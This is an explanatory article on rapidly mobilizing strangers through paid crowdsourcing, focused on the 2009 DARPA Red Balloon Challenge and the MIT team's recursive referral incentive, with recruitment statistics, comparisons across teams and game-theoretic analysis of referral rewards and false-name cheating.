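# Rapid mobilization of strangers through paid crowdsourcing

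## What rapid mobilization of strangers is and how it is measured

Crowdsourcing means giving a task to a large, open group of people instead of to one's own staff. Much of it is done without hurry, as when volunteers write an encyclopedia over years or workers on an online marketplace label pictures for small payments. In rapid mobilization, many people who have never met must do something within hours or days, often in the physical world. The question is how quickly a coordinator with money, but with no staff or acquaintances on the spot, can get that many strangers to act. The coordinator, which may be a person, a team or an AI system, sets the task, offers the reward and collects the results from a distance.

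AI systems make the question more pressing. An AI agent can write to thousands of people at once and pay them if it has access to an account, but it has no body, so it usually needs a person for any step that happens in a park or on a doorstep.

### The balloon hunt

The best-known test is the DARPA Network Challenge, also called the Red Balloon Challenge, held on 5 December 2009. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had announced it on 29 October. DARPA would moor ten red weather balloons, each eight feet across, at undisclosed places in the contiguous United States. The first team to report the correct locations of all ten would get 40,000 dollars.

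*Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang et al., 2011) describes the rules. Each balloon hung at a public site visible from a road, and a DARPA agent stood beside it to hand out certificates. The balloons went up at 10 a.m. Eastern time and were due to come down at 5 p.m. local time. Teams entered their guesses on a website and learned which ones were right. DARPA was ready to put the balloons up again the next day and to take answers for up to a week.

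Anyone walking past could spot a balloon, but covering a whole country was hard. An analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency called the problem "impossible", according to DARPA's project report (2010). DARPA (2011) later told Congress that the military was interested because a network of people with the right incentives might supplement very expensive surveillance systems, and in some cases replace them.

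A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in under nine hours. It had promised to split the prize by a rule now known as the recursive incentive, which pays whoever completes the task, then pays that person's recruiter half as much, the recruiter's recruiter half of that, and so on up the chain.

The team illustrated its reward scheme with an example of four people. Alice joins and receives a personal web link, which she emails to Bob. Bob signs up through it and posts his own link on Facebook, where his friend Carol sees it. Carol joins and posts her link on Twitter. Dave joins through Carol's link, spots a balloon and is the first to report it. The team had set aside 4,000 dollars for each balloon. Dave gets 2,000, Carol 1,000, Bob 500 and Alice 250, and the remaining 250 goes to charity.

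Tang and colleagues give two reasons for not paying Dave the whole 4,000. With a flat finder's fee, Carol gains nothing by telling Dave about the hunt and may lose by it, since he would be competing for the money. And a person living abroad, who has no chance of seeing a balloon, would have no reason to pass the message on, even though that person might well have a cousin in Memphis who could see one.

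The money was also a contingent reward, meaning that the coordinator owes it only if the task succeeds. Dave would get his 2,000 dollars only if he was the first to report the location and MIT beat every other team. If MIT had lost, it would have owed nothing, no matter how many people had spent their Saturday looking. This is very different from a wage, and people who respond to one may not respond to the other.

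### Counting recruits

Researchers describe this kind of recruitment with a few measures, most of which are also used to study epidemics. A hypothetical example with eight people illustrates them.

Erin reads about a task in the newspaper and signs up. She recruits Farid, Grace and Hugo. Farid then recruits Ines and Jonas, and Grace recruits Kemal. Hugo, Ines, Jonas and Kemal recruit no one. Leo also signs up after reading the same newspaper, but he tells no one about the task.

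Erin and Leo are seeds, participants who join without being recruited by another participant. A referral tree shows who recruited whom, starting from a seed. Erin's tree has seven people, including her, and Leo's has only him. The branching factor is the average number of new participants each participant recruits. Here, eight participants recruited six people, so it is 0.75. The attrition rate is the share of participants who recruit nobody, which is five of the eight, or about 63 percent.

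Excluding Leo raises the branching factor to 0.86 and lowers attrition to 57 percent, although nobody has behaved any differently. This matters when comparing studies. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), the MIT team's own analysis, gives the branching factor both with and without people like Leo, but gives the attrition rate only without them, so that rate is lower than it would be if everyone were counted.

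A branching factor above 1 means that each round of recruits is larger than the one before. Below 1 the rounds shrink, and recruitment dies out unless new seeds arrive. There is a catch in reading the figure after the event, however. Every participant who is not a seed has exactly one recruiter, so the average over a finished campaign always comes out below 1, even for a campaign that grew explosively for a while. What matters is how far below. If *b* is the branching factor over the whole campaign, then

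total sign-ups = seeds ÷ (1 − *b*)

In the invented case, this comes to 2 ÷ 0.25, or eight. Counting the seed itself, each seed yields two sign-ups at a branching factor of 0.5, ten at 0.9, and twenty at 0.95. A modest improvement in people's willingness to recruit therefore adds many sign-ups when *b* is already near 1 and very few when it is low. A coordinator who cannot raise *b* can still increase sign-ups by buying or attracting more seeds.

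A campaign's reach also depends on where its first recruits are. In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, a retrospective on the balloon hunt and its successors, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) point out that recruitment chains stay short when the branching factor is below 1, so the first recruits largely determine how far a campaign spreads. In their simulations of a nationwide campaign, starting in a state whose residents had friends spread evenly over the rest of the country tended to work better than starting in one whose residents had ties to only a few other states.

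None of these measures counts people who know of the task and would report a find, but neither sign up nor recruit others. *The limits of social mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) calls this passive recruitment. For example, Kemal mentions the task to his sister Mina over dinner. She never visits the website, but she would phone in if she saw a balloon. Passive recruits leave no trace unless they find something, so researchers can only guess how many there are.

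### Hearing of a task, signing up and doing it

Figures for the size of a mobilized crowd depend on who counts as a participant. DARPA put the number in the balloon hunt at roughly 350,000, including both active searchers and people who merely knew about the contest and were willing to report a balloon. Some teams estimated that there were more than a million passive participants alone, counting anyone who had seen a news story and might make the connection on passing a balloon. The MIT team's website drew about 100,000 people, of whom some 4,400 signed up, but the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many people went out and looked.

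Far more people may hear about a task or sign up for it than act on it. A Harvard Business School graduate who led another team claimed almost two million "impressions" from alumni emails, tweets and a news story, but the team reported no balloons. A group of five universities signed up observers in advance, but only a handful took part on the day, and they produced one valid location.

Participants also had to do very little in this case, just notice a balloon, work out the address and send a message. DARPA thought that the ease of taking part and the feeling of playing a game had helped the MIT scheme. A task that takes an afternoon or carries some risk would presumably lose many more people between hearing about it and doing it.

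Speed can be measured as task time or mobilization time. The famous nine hours is task time, which began when the balloons went up. Mobilization time runs from a coordinator's first call to the completed task. The 2013 simulation paper puts it at about 48 hours for the MIT team, because the team had started recruiting two days earlier. By then the contest had been public for five weeks, and national newspapers and broadcasters had covered it in the final few days. DARPA's project report also uses the term "mobilization time", but for how long before the launch a team started work. The nine-hour figure doesn't show how fast an unknown coordinator could start from nothing, and the 48-hour figure may not either.

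### Earlier searches through acquaintances

Social scientists had been sending messages through chains of acquaintances for decades before the balloon hunt, though without paying anyone. In the late 1960s Travers and Milgram, in *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem*, recruited 296 volunteers in Nebraska and Boston and gave each a folder meant for a stockbroker who worked in Boston. Volunteers who did not know the stockbroker could mail the folder only to a personal acquaintance who seemed more likely to know him. Each recipient got the same instructions.

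Of the 296 volunteers, 217 sent the folder on, and 64 folders arrived, after passing through an average of 5.2 intermediaries. The short chains made the study famous as the source of "six degrees of separation". The losses, which are at least as interesting for mobilization, were about 27 percent of the folders at each of the first two steps. Travers and Milgram thought people either lacked the motivation to take part or did not know whom to send the folder to.

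Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003), in *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, repeated the exercise by email, with more than 60,000 participants and 18 targets in 13 countries. They first tried buying a list of addresses and writing to strangers cold. Fewer than one in 200 responded, as Dodds and colleagues note in their supplement, and the volunteers came only after the project had attracted press coverage around the world. A report in the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, gave the outcome: 24,163 chains started and 384 reached their targets, which is 1.6 percent. (The lower figure of 0.4 percent, which often appears in the literature, divides the 384 by everyone who was assigned a target, including people who never sent a message.)

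Small differences in people's willingness to pass a message on compound along a chain. In the email study, about 37 percent of recipients passed the message on at each step after the first, compared with roughly 75 percent in the 1960s. At 75 percent, about 18 in 100 chains would remain unbroken after six steps, compared with about 1 in 390 at 37 percent.

Dodds and colleagues attributed the broken chains to "lack of interest or incentive, not difficulty", in a passage that the MIT team later quoted, and concluded that success "depends sensitively on individual incentives". The psychologist Judith Kleinfeld argued instead that the broken chains may show a society more like "a bowl of lumpy oatmeal", with many small worlds only loosely connected, or not connected at all. Goel, Muhamad and Watts (2009), in *Social Search in "Small-World" Experiments*, reanalyzed 162,328 email chains, accounting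 for some kinds of people dropping out more than others, and found some support for both views. If nobody dropped out, about half of all chains would arrive within six or seven steps, but the average would be much longer because some pairs of people can hardly find each other at all. Better incentives would presumably help the shorter chains more than those between people who can hardly find each other.

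The MIT team drew on the 2003 study, according to Tang and colleagues, and attached money to every link. Its task was also easier. In the email experiment, each sender chose one next person, so a single uninterested recipient could end the chain, whereas a balloon hunter could invite everyone they knew. Balloon hunters also didn't have to work out a route to a particular stranger, because the message only had to reach someone who would pass a balloon. The email experiments are good evidence that unpaid strangers drop out quickly, but they cannot show how much of the difference in 2009 came from the money.

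There are several kinds of evidence on that point and on speed generally. The record of the 2009 contest shows what one winning team achieved, and later contests add examples of failure. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what a self-interested person should do when offered referral pay. They can also rerun the hunt hundreds of times in simulations, but they have to guess how many people are like Mina. Controlled experiments can separate the effect of pay from that of publicity, but Rutherford and colleagues noted in 2013 that randomized trials on the scale of a balloon hunt were mostly infeasible. Present-day cases of paid recruitment by criminals, and lately by AI agents, most closely resemble recruitment by a coordinator whom nobody knows, but cases that went unnoticed are mostly missing from the record.

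## The 2009 balloon hunt: who was recruited, how fast, and with what result

The balloon hunt's famous nine hours followed a much longer process. DARPA kept a dated timeline, logged the teams' guesses and interviewed 53 competitors afterwards, so the record shows fairly well who joined, when, and how many balloons each team found.

### Five weeks of publicity, a day and a half of recruiting

DARPA's director, Regina Dugan, announced the contest on 29 October 2009. The Huffington Post ran the news that day, and the technology site Slashdot followed on 1 November. DARPA expected word to spread from person to person after that, but for the next month its contest website drew only about 1,000 new visitors a day. After the New York Times ran a story on 1 December, MSNBC, National Public Radio, Rachel Maddow's television show and CNN covered the contest within days, and traffic rose to as many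 as 20,000 visits a day. On those figures, the site probably had more traffic in the last five days than in the month before.

Trewhitt, who co-led the Georgia Tech team, recalls in *Learning from the DARPA Network Challenge* that DARPA deliberately under-publicized the contest to test the teams. Its officials were surprised that so few established groups took part, and had thought the Boy Scouts, for example, would make excellent competitors.

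Riley Crane, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, heard about the contest only a few days beforehand, when a friend in Switzerland emailed him and jokingly asked which MIT team would solve it. Crane then spent two sleepless nights coding a website, according to Popular Science's *MIT Harnesses Online Crowds to Beat Darpa Balloon Challenge*. The site opened on 3 December, and the MIT team sent its first recruiting emails the same day. Almost 4,400 people signed up in the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up, or about two a minute.

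By 5:38 p.m. Eastern time, the MIT team had correctly located nine of the ten balloons, according to DARPA (2009), which recorded the time of each guess to the second. For the tenth, in Atlanta, it had entered a location in Providence, Rhode Island, and half an hour later it tried northern New Jersey. It entered the correct location at 6:52:41 p.m., almost 8 hours and 53 minutes after the launch. The Atlanta balloon was due to come down at 5 p.m., so the team probably spent the last two hours sorting through reports it already had.

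Georgia Tech had been close behind, and may have been ahead for a time. It had correctly located eight balloons by 4:31 p.m., then tried more than a dozen wrong places for the one in Miami before finding it at 6:59 p.m. It never found the balloon in Katy, Texas, and instead entered Albany, New York, where someone had faked a photograph of a balloon.

(DARPA's DARPA history page now gives the winning time as "less than seven hours". Someone may have read the clock time, 6:52, as a duration.)

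The nine hours do not include the recruiting, a few days of planning and coding, or five weeks of free publicity from DARPA and the press.

### Who joined the MIT team

Accounts differ on how many people the MIT team recruited. Pickard and colleagues put the number at almost 4,400 in the *Science* version of their analysis. Discover's *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt* reports that more than 4,600 people contributed. In *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, the team later wrote that more than 5,000 joined, and DARPA says the scheme reached almost 5,400. None of these sources explains the difference. The lowest figure counts only people recruited before the launch, so the higher ones may include people who joined on the day.

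Leaving out the team itself, the sign-ups formed 845 referral trees. The largest had 602 people and the deepest had 14 levels. (The team's later account has 15, perhaps because it counts the team as a level.) Excluding lone sign-ups, the branching factor was 0.93 and the attrition rate was 56 percent. Including them, the branching factor was 0.80.

Pickard and colleagues don't give the number of lone sign-ups, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Let *T* be the number of trees with at least two people. At a branching factor of 0.93, those trees hold *T* ÷ 0.07 people. The other 845 − *T* trees are single people, and everyone together comes to about 4,400:

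*T* ÷ 0.07 + (845 − *T*) = 4,400

This gives a *T* of roughly 270, so nearly 600 of the 845 seeds recruited nobody, and the rest headed trees that averaged about 14 people. About 62 percent of all participants recruited no one.

Recruitment was uneven even among the trees that grew. The largest tree held about a seventh of all sign-ups. The number of people each participant recruited roughly followed a power law, in which most people recruit very few others and a handful recruit a great many. If the person at the top of the largest tree had not passed on the link, the team might have had several hundred fewer members.

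DARPA described the network as growing from "just four initial nodes", meaning the four people the MIT team started with. That makes the chain of referrals sound more important than it may have been. Each of the 845 seeds joined without an invitation from another participant. Some of them presumably heard from the team's own emails and some from the press or from busy websites, and the published figures do not separate them. (How much of the team's success came from the money and how much from publicity is still in dispute.)

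Recruits signed up quickly, in two daytime bursts on the Friday before the contest and the Saturday it took place. Pickard and colleagues had no record of when people sent their invitations, so they measured the time from each recruiter's sign-up to the sign-ups of the people they recruited. The curve they fitted implies an average gap of a little over nine hours. At that pace a chain would add about eight levels in three days, so the 14-level tree must have included some unusually quick recruiters.

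Pickard and colleagues also estimated where participants lived from their internet addresses. Recruits tended to live farther from their recruiters than one would expect from other researchers' map of friendships on LiveJournal, a blogging site. They suggest that people tried harder to recruit distant friends because a more scattered group had a better chance of passing a balloon. About a third of the tweets that spread news of the team came from outside the United States.

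### A slower campaign with a laptop as the prize

Pickard and colleagues judged how well the recruitment trees had grown by comparing them with a marketing campaign in eleven European countries. Iribarren and Moro had tracked that campaign from start to finish in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (2007). An IT company invited readers to recommend its online newsletter to friends and colleagues. Participants typed up to four email addresses at a time into a web form, and a server sent each person a coded link. If the recipient clicked on it, both recipient and sender were entered in a draw for a laptop.

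The message reached 31,183 people. Of these, 7,153 started by recommending the newsletter unprompted by another participant, 2,112 passed it on after a friend had sent it to them, and 21,918 received it and did nothing more. That means 8.79 percent of the people who heard from a friend passed the message on, to an average of 2.96 others. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.26. (Using slightly revised data, Iribarren and Moro (2011), in *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, put them at 8.36 percent and 0.25.)

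Pickard and colleagues compare the newsletter's attrition rate of 91 percent with 56 percent for their own MIT scheme. They also describe the newsletter's 0.26 as the number of people each spreader got to sign up, against 0.93 for MIT. These comparisons make the MIT scheme look better than it should. The 0.26 is the number of new *forwarders* each forwarder brought in, so it leaves out people who clicked on the link but did not forward it. The 91 percent leaves out the newsletter's seeds, who all forwarded the message by definition, while the MIT figure includes its seeds.

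The gap is smaller, but still large, when the newsletter campaign is counted the way the MIT team counted its own. The 21,918 people who passed nothing on are then 70 percent of everyone the newsletter campaign reached, compared with 56 percent for MIT. The branching factor is 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MIT, so each seed accounts for about four people in the newsletter campaign and about 14 in the balloon hunt. These figures may understate MIT's advantage, since clicking on a link takes less effort than signing up.

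The difference in speed is clearer. People who forwarded the newsletter waited an average of a day and a half, and one waited 69 days. The largest newsletter tree reached 146 people in a three-month campaign, while the MIT team's largest reached 602 within three days. The fixed launch date, a Saturday, probably helped, because invitations to join the hunt were useless after that day.

Both campaigns depended heavily on a few people. Only about 2 percent of newsletter participants sent more than ten recommendations, but they were responsible for most of the large recommendation trees. One tree in Spain had 122 people. Iribarren and Moro calculated that if everyone had sent close to the average number of messages, a tree that large would occur about once in a trillion seeds.

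The share of recipients willing to forward also varied between countries, from about 6 percent in France to more than 11 percent in Spain, even though the offer was the same everywhere. Iribarren and Moro estimated that the campaign would have started to grow by itself if about 19 percent had forwarded.

### How the other teams did

The MIT team was one of many, and most of the others recruited people differently. The table draws on DARPA's interviews and final standings.

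| Team | How it reached people | When it began | Balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | Recursive incentive | Two days before | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Pledge to charity, media interviews, search ranking | Three weeks before | 9 |
| Red Balloon Race | Facebook invitations; pay for finding, confirming and referring | Final week | 8 |
| George Hotz | A tweet to his followers | One hour before | 8, four by trading |
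| Groundspeak | Emails to geocachers | Two days before | 7 |
| Nerdfighters | A video for fans of a video blog | One or two days before | 7 |
| iSchools | Public posts, plus messages to students, staff and alumni | Two weeks before | 6 |
| i-Neighbors | Existing users of a neighborhood-watch site | No recruiting | 6 |
| Spot Big Red | Videos, promised payouts, a search advertisement | Within two weeks of the announcement | 1 |
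| Harvard Business School alumni | Alumni emails, tweets, a news story | Not recorded | 0 |

Red Balloon Race, which two recent MIT graduates started, does not appear in the standings by name, but it is apparently the entry listed as Chris Rodriguez and Tara Chang of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The standings list six balloons for i-Neighbors, but DARPA's project report credits it with three.

An early start did not help much. DARPA concluded that the time a team took to mobilize was "not a significant factor in relative performance". Spot Big Red began weeks ahead with catchy videos, a memorable web address and a promising payout scheme, but it attracted no press coverage, signed up few people and reported one balloon. George Hotz, a hacker famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, learned of the contest the day before and announced his effort an hour before the launch. His followers found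 four balloons, and he located another four by trading information with other teams.

Hotz could start that late because he already had a Twitter following, which DARPA puts at almost 50,000 and Pickard and colleagues at more than 35,000. Groundspeak, which runs the largest network for geocaching, a hobby in which people use GPS to find hidden containers, already had hundreds of thousands of paying members. It also knew where they lived, so it could ask someone nearby to check a report. The Nerdfighters had a regular following of about 5,000, but their video had more than 90,000 views within a day. They then had about 2,000 people actively looking and a list of more than 2,000 phone numbers for sending people to check reports. Describing these groups as mobilizing in an hour or a day is fair, but it leaves out the years it took to build them.

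Georgia Tech came closest to building a following without paying anyone. It promised any winnings to the American Red Cross and launched its website three weeks before the contest. By the time the contest began, the site had drawn about 3,000 visitors and the team's Facebook group had 850 members, according to Scientific American's *Inflated Expectations*. About 1,400 people eventually joined. The effort cost $200, according to a Georgia Tech news release. The team also asked a major shipping company to have its drivers look out for balloons, but the company declined, citing driver safety. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Trewhitt recalled a few other unsuccessful approaches to companies and said he thought a month was too short for most large corporations to decide.

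The number of balloons a team located is also a poor measure of how many its own people spotted. By the end of the day, Twitter users had posted five correct locations among false ones, and only twelve teams located more than five. The iSchools team, a group from five universities, got five of its six locations from public posts. Teams also traded sightings, which DARPA's rules tacitly allowed. i-Neighbors neither recruited nor traded, so its five or six balloons are probably the best indication of how many an existing network would report if its organizers simply asked.

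### What the figure of 350,000 counts

DARPA estimated that about 350,000 people took part, actively or passively. It based this figure on its interviews and the teams' estimates of their own network sizes. Nobody counted the searchers, and DARPA did not publish a breakdown of the total. Groundspeak had hundreds of thousands of paying members and several hundred thousand more users of its free service, so its mailing list alone could account for much of the estimate.

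DARPA told Congress that 4,367 people registered on the contest website, including 189 from outside the United States. This count is separate from the 4,400 or so people who joined the MIT team. Pickard and colleagues mistook it for the number of teams in the first version of their paper, which mentions 4,000 teams. Several members of a team could register separately, and DARPA thought there were between 50 and 100 serious teams. DARPA received 922 submissions, and 58 teams located at least two balloons.

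About 4,400 people signed up with the MIT team before the launch. The team received more than 200 reports of balloons, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. That is more than 100 sign-ups for each accurate report, although some of those reports came from people who had not signed up beforehand.

### What a finder had to do

Finding a balloon usually took very little effort. The balloons were visible from a road in the middle of a Saturday, in places like Union Square in San Francisco and Centennial Olympic Park in Atlanta. A passer-by who had never heard of the contest could ask the DARPA staff what was going on and leave with a certificate showing the balloon's exact coordinates.

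*Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* based partly on conversations with members of the MIT team, describes winners who found a balloon before joining a team. They signed up during the contest to collect the money and reported their balloon almost immediately. Nobody interviewed the finders systematically, so it is unclear how many did this.

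Georgia Tech had the same experience. Its 1,400 members could watch only a tiny part of the country, and Trewhitt says most of its tips came from people who saw a balloon, chatted with the DARPA representative and then searched for teams on Google. The team's high ranking in the search results brought in more sightings than its membership did. Because these people looked for a team only after seeing a balloon, sign-ups by Saturday morning are a poor guide to who would find the balloons.

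Some people resisted even slightly harder requests. When Georgia Tech needed to check a sighting, it phoned nearby businesses and asked employees to step outside and look. Trewhitt wrote in another post for Communications of the ACM that some walked a considerable distance to do so, while others said they had no time.

DARPA first discussed having teams search for individual employees hidden among the general public, but it chose balloons because of concerns about privacy and appearances. Searching for employees could have been much harder, because few people would notice a stranger in a crowd and even fewer would walk up and ask for a certificate.

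## Why paying recruiters as well as finders spreads a task: the mathematics

The MIT team credited its fast growth to its payment rule, under which a new recruit competes with the recruiter for the money but may also earn the recruiter a share of it. The mathematics of the rule mostly concerns which of these effects matters more.

### The payments and the budget

Let *v* be the money available for one balloon, which was 4,000 dollars, and let *r* be the number of people in the chain from the seed to the finder. The person in position *k* of the chain receives

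*v* ÷ 2^(*r* − *k* + 1)

The finder is in position *r* and so gets half of *v*. Counting back to the seed, the total for one balloon is

*v* × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^*r*) = *v* × (1 − 1/2^*r*)

The total payout is always less than the budget *v*, because each payment takes only half of what is left. In the chain of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, *r* is 4, and the team pays out 15/16 of the money, or 3,750 dollars. A chain of 14 people would leave about 24 cents unspent. A coordinator can therefore make the offer without knowing how long the chains will get.

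Payments for different balloons add up. In an example from Pickard and colleagues, one person heads a chain of three people that ends at one balloon and a chain of four that ends at another, and collects 500 dollars for the first balloon and 250 dollars for the second.

### Why a flat reward keeps people quiet

Suppose ten people are looking for one balloon, and one of them is sure to find it, with each equally likely to. If the finder gets the whole $4,000, Carol, one of the ten, can expect $400 on average. If she tells Dave and he becomes the eleventh searcher, her average falls to about $364. Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues point out in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* that the same problem arises in raffles and in Bitcoin, where people who hear some news compete for a single prize and so have reason not to share the news.

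Under the recursive incentive, Carol's expected payment is only 200 dollars at first, but it rises to 273 dollars if she tells Dave. Of that, 182 dollars comes from her own chance of finding the balloon and 91 dollars from the share she would get if Dave found it.

An ordinary referral fee, paid only to the finder's direct recruiter, would give Carol the same reason to tell Dave, but no reason to tell people who could only pass the message on. The recursive incentive gives her a reason to tell them too. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which tried the recursive incentive on real people in an innovation contest, describes this as the incentive's main advantage over an ordinary referral fee.

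Carol's reluctance depends on the assumption that the ten would have found the balloon anyway. If each person searches a separate area and has a small, fixed chance of success, Dave's joining doesn't reduce her chance of winning. A flat reward then gives her no reason either to tell others about the search or to keep it from them. Pickard and colleagues treat these cases as two extremes and expect real searches to fall between them. Under the recursive incentive, Carol benefits from recruiting at both extremes.

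### A game for five people

The MIT paper includes a small game that shows what happens when everybody reasons like Carol. Two seeds, Nadia and Omar, each have one friend they could recruit. A third, Priya, has nobody to recruit. Again, someone is sure to find the balloon, and everyone who has joined is equally likely to be the one who does.

If neither Nadia nor Omar recruits, three people search and each can expect a third of the finder's payment. If only Nadia recruits, four people search. She gets the full finder's payment if she finds the balloon and half as much if her friend does, so she can expect (1 + 1/2) ÷ 4, or 0.375 of the payment. Omar's expected share drops to 0.25. If both recruit, five people search, and Nadia and Omar can each expect 1.5 ÷ 5, or 0.30.

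| | Omar keeps quiet | Omar recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia keeps quiet | 0.33 each | Nadia 0.25, Omar 0.375 |
| Nadia recruits | Nadia 0.375, Omar 0.25 | 0.30 each |

Nadia and Omar each do better by recruiting, whatever the other does, so recruiting is what game theorists call a dominant choice. Both therefore recruit and end up with 0.30 each (600 dollars), although they would have had 0.33 each (667 dollars) if neither had recruited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the better choice for themselves and both end up worse off. Priya, who has no choice to make, goes from 667 dollars to 400.

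If the same game has a flat reward of 4,000 dollars instead, Nadia does better by not recruiting. Recruiting would lower her payoff from 1,333 dollars to 1,000 if Omar kept quiet, and from 1,000 to 800 if he recruited.

The coordinator gets five searchers instead of three, and the average payout rises only from $2,000 to $2,400. But three searchers would have found the balloon anyway, so within the game the extra two can only speed up the search.

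### When everyone recruits

Pickard and colleagues prove that, in larger groups, everyone recruiting is a Nash equilibrium as long as no referral tree holds more than half of the participants. This means that nobody gains by being the only one not to recruit. Recruiting may not be the best choice against every possible behavior of the others.

To see where the half comes from, suppose Carol would bring in *m* people, directly or through others, and that *k* people, including Carol, would take part without them. If she keeps quiet, she can expect 1/*k* of a finder's payment. If she recruits, she can expect (1 + *S*) ÷ (*k* + *m*), where *S* adds up 1/2 for each direct recruit, 1/4 for each of their recruits, and so on. Recruiting is better when

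*k* × *S* > *m*

The worst case for Carol is a single line in which each person recruits one other, because *S* then stays below 1 however long the line gets. Even then, the inequality holds as long as her tree has no more than half of the participants. If she recruits all *m* people herself, *S* is *m*/2, and she gains whenever *k* is more than 2. The MIT team's largest tree had 602 of about 4,400 participants, well under half.

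This proof assumes that people recruit either all their friends or none. The 2010 version of the paper also argues that people who can choose whom to recruit will still recruit all their friends if at least three quarters of participants are outside their trees, but that is not always true. Suppose there are 1,000 participants, including 100 friends of Carol's who recruit nobody and one friend who starts a line of 100 people. Recruiting everyone gives Carol 52 ÷ 1,000, or 0.052 of a finder's payment. If she leaves out the friend with the long line, she gets 51 ÷ 900, or 0.057, because the line would add 100 rivals and earn her very little. Such a long line is unlikely, though, and Carol couldn't predict it, so this gap probably matters little in practice.

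Another assumption may matter more. When people can hear of the task from several friends, the proof requires that a seed never gets fewer recruits because another seed stayed silent. This assumption fails if some people join only after two friends have asked them, which is quite likely if the task is strange or risky.

*Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) reaches a stronger conclusion with a different method. It starts from the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings by what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. On its own, the Shapley value discourages recruiting. If Carol and Dave could both find the same balloon, each would get half the credit, but Carol would get all of it if she never told Dave about the search.

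Zhang and Zhao therefore count Dave's contribution only when Carol has joined too, since he would not have heard of the task without her. They also give each person twice the weight of the one before. This produces the MIT team's payments and makes inviting everybody the best choice whatever others do. But their version for a search lets only one person supply the answer, so Dave can never beat Carol to a balloon, and the model leaves out the rivalry that makes a flat reward fail.

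### Inventing recruits

The MIT rule is open to false-name attacks. Suppose Dave has spotted a balloon but not yet reported it. He signs up three invented people in a line below him and reports the balloon as the last of them. The chain now has seven names, four of which are Dave's, and he collects 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 250 = 3,750 dollars instead of 2,000. Carol's share falls from 1,000 dollars to 125, and Bob's from 500 to 62.50. With enough false names, Dave could take almost all of the 4,000 dollars.

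The coordinator loses little, since the total payout rises only from 3,750 dollars to 3,969. Most of Dave's gain comes from the people who recruited him. If Carol expects finders to do this, she has much less reason to recruit them. Carol could also cheat by placing an invented person between herself and Dave, which would raise her share from 1,000 dollars to 1,500 at the expense of Alice, Bob and the charity.

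But Dave gains nothing by ignoring Carol's link and signing up directly on the website, because the finder gets 2,000 dollars regardless of the chain's length.

Pickard and colleagues found no successful false-name attacks in their data and suggest that the contest may have been too short for people to notice the opportunity. Some attacks may also have gone undetected, because a line of invented recruits can look like any other chain. For future use, they propose certified addresses, reputation ratings or criminal prosecution. Address checks and ratings would presumably slow sign-up, which is a drawback when the whole campaign lasts two days.

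### Letting recruiters set their own cut

The theory behind this kind of reward predates the balloon hunt. In 2005 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan introduced query incentive networks, a model of someone seeking an answer through friends of friends. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, explains and extends the model.

A person with a question offers friends a reward for the answer. A friend who knows the answer collects the reward, and one who doesn't can offer their own friends a smaller reward and keep the difference. Those friends can do the same. One person in *n* knows the answer, and passing it back costs each person one unit of money. A middleman who keeps a large cut earns more if the answer comes back, but the question does not spread as far.

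How much the first person must offer depends on *b*, the average number of further people each person can ask. This is not comparable with the 0.93 measured in the balloon hunt, which counts people who actually signed up. If *b* is below 1, there are soon no more people to ask, and no reward is large enough when answers are rare. If *b* is above 2, the reward only has to grow with the logarithm of *n*, so making an answer a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to the reward. If *b* is between 1 and 2, the reward must grow much faster, as a power of *n*. This is surprising because the question can still spread indefinitely in that range, and someone with the answer is probably only a few steps away.

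The middlemen's cuts explain the difference. When answers are rare, asking one more round of people multiplies the chance of success by about *b*. A middleman will give up enough money to pay for another round only if the better odds make up for the smaller cut. The equations of Arcaute and colleagues imply, roughly, that

extra reward for the next round = 1 + (extra reward for the last round) ÷ (*b* − 1)

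With *b* at 3, this settles at about two units per round. With *b* at 1.5, it roughly doubles every round.

Arcaute and colleagues found that the threshold at 2 holds for a wide range of networks but disappears when the person asking wants to be almost certain of an answer. If the acceptable chance of failure is 1 in *n*, the reward becomes very large for any *b*. This matters for a contest like DARPA's, in which a team had to find every balloon. A team with an independent 90 percent chance of finding each balloon would find all ten only 35 percent of the time.

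In 2012 Manuel Cebrian, a member of the MIT team, and three colleagues analyzed an alternative they called a split contract. The finder receives a set reward and passes an agreed fraction of it to the recruiter, who passes a fraction of that to their own recruiter, and so on. The MIT rule amounts to a split contract with the fraction fixed at one half. Dave gets 4,000 dollars and gives Carol 2,000, Carol gives Bob 1,000, Bob gives Alice 500, and Alice gives 250 to charity.

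According to the summary in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013), a reward that grows with the logarithm of *n* is enough under split contracts for any *b* above 1, so the threshold at 2 disappears. One likely reason is that the finder's pay no longer shrinks with each middleman. Near-certain success still requires a very large reward.

### Rules that resist false names

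Chen and colleagues also show that split contracts cannot stop people from using false names. When people negotiate their own fractions, a single invented recruit is enough. Dave agrees with his invented recruit that it will pass nothing up to him, and reports the balloon in its name. Dave owes Carol only a fraction of what he receives in his own name, so she gets nothing.

The older scheme, in which each person offers the next a fixed sum, does not have this problem. The finder already keeps the whole sum offered, and a middleman who adds false names gains only what they could have gained by taking a larger cut. But that scheme is very expensive when *b* is below 2.

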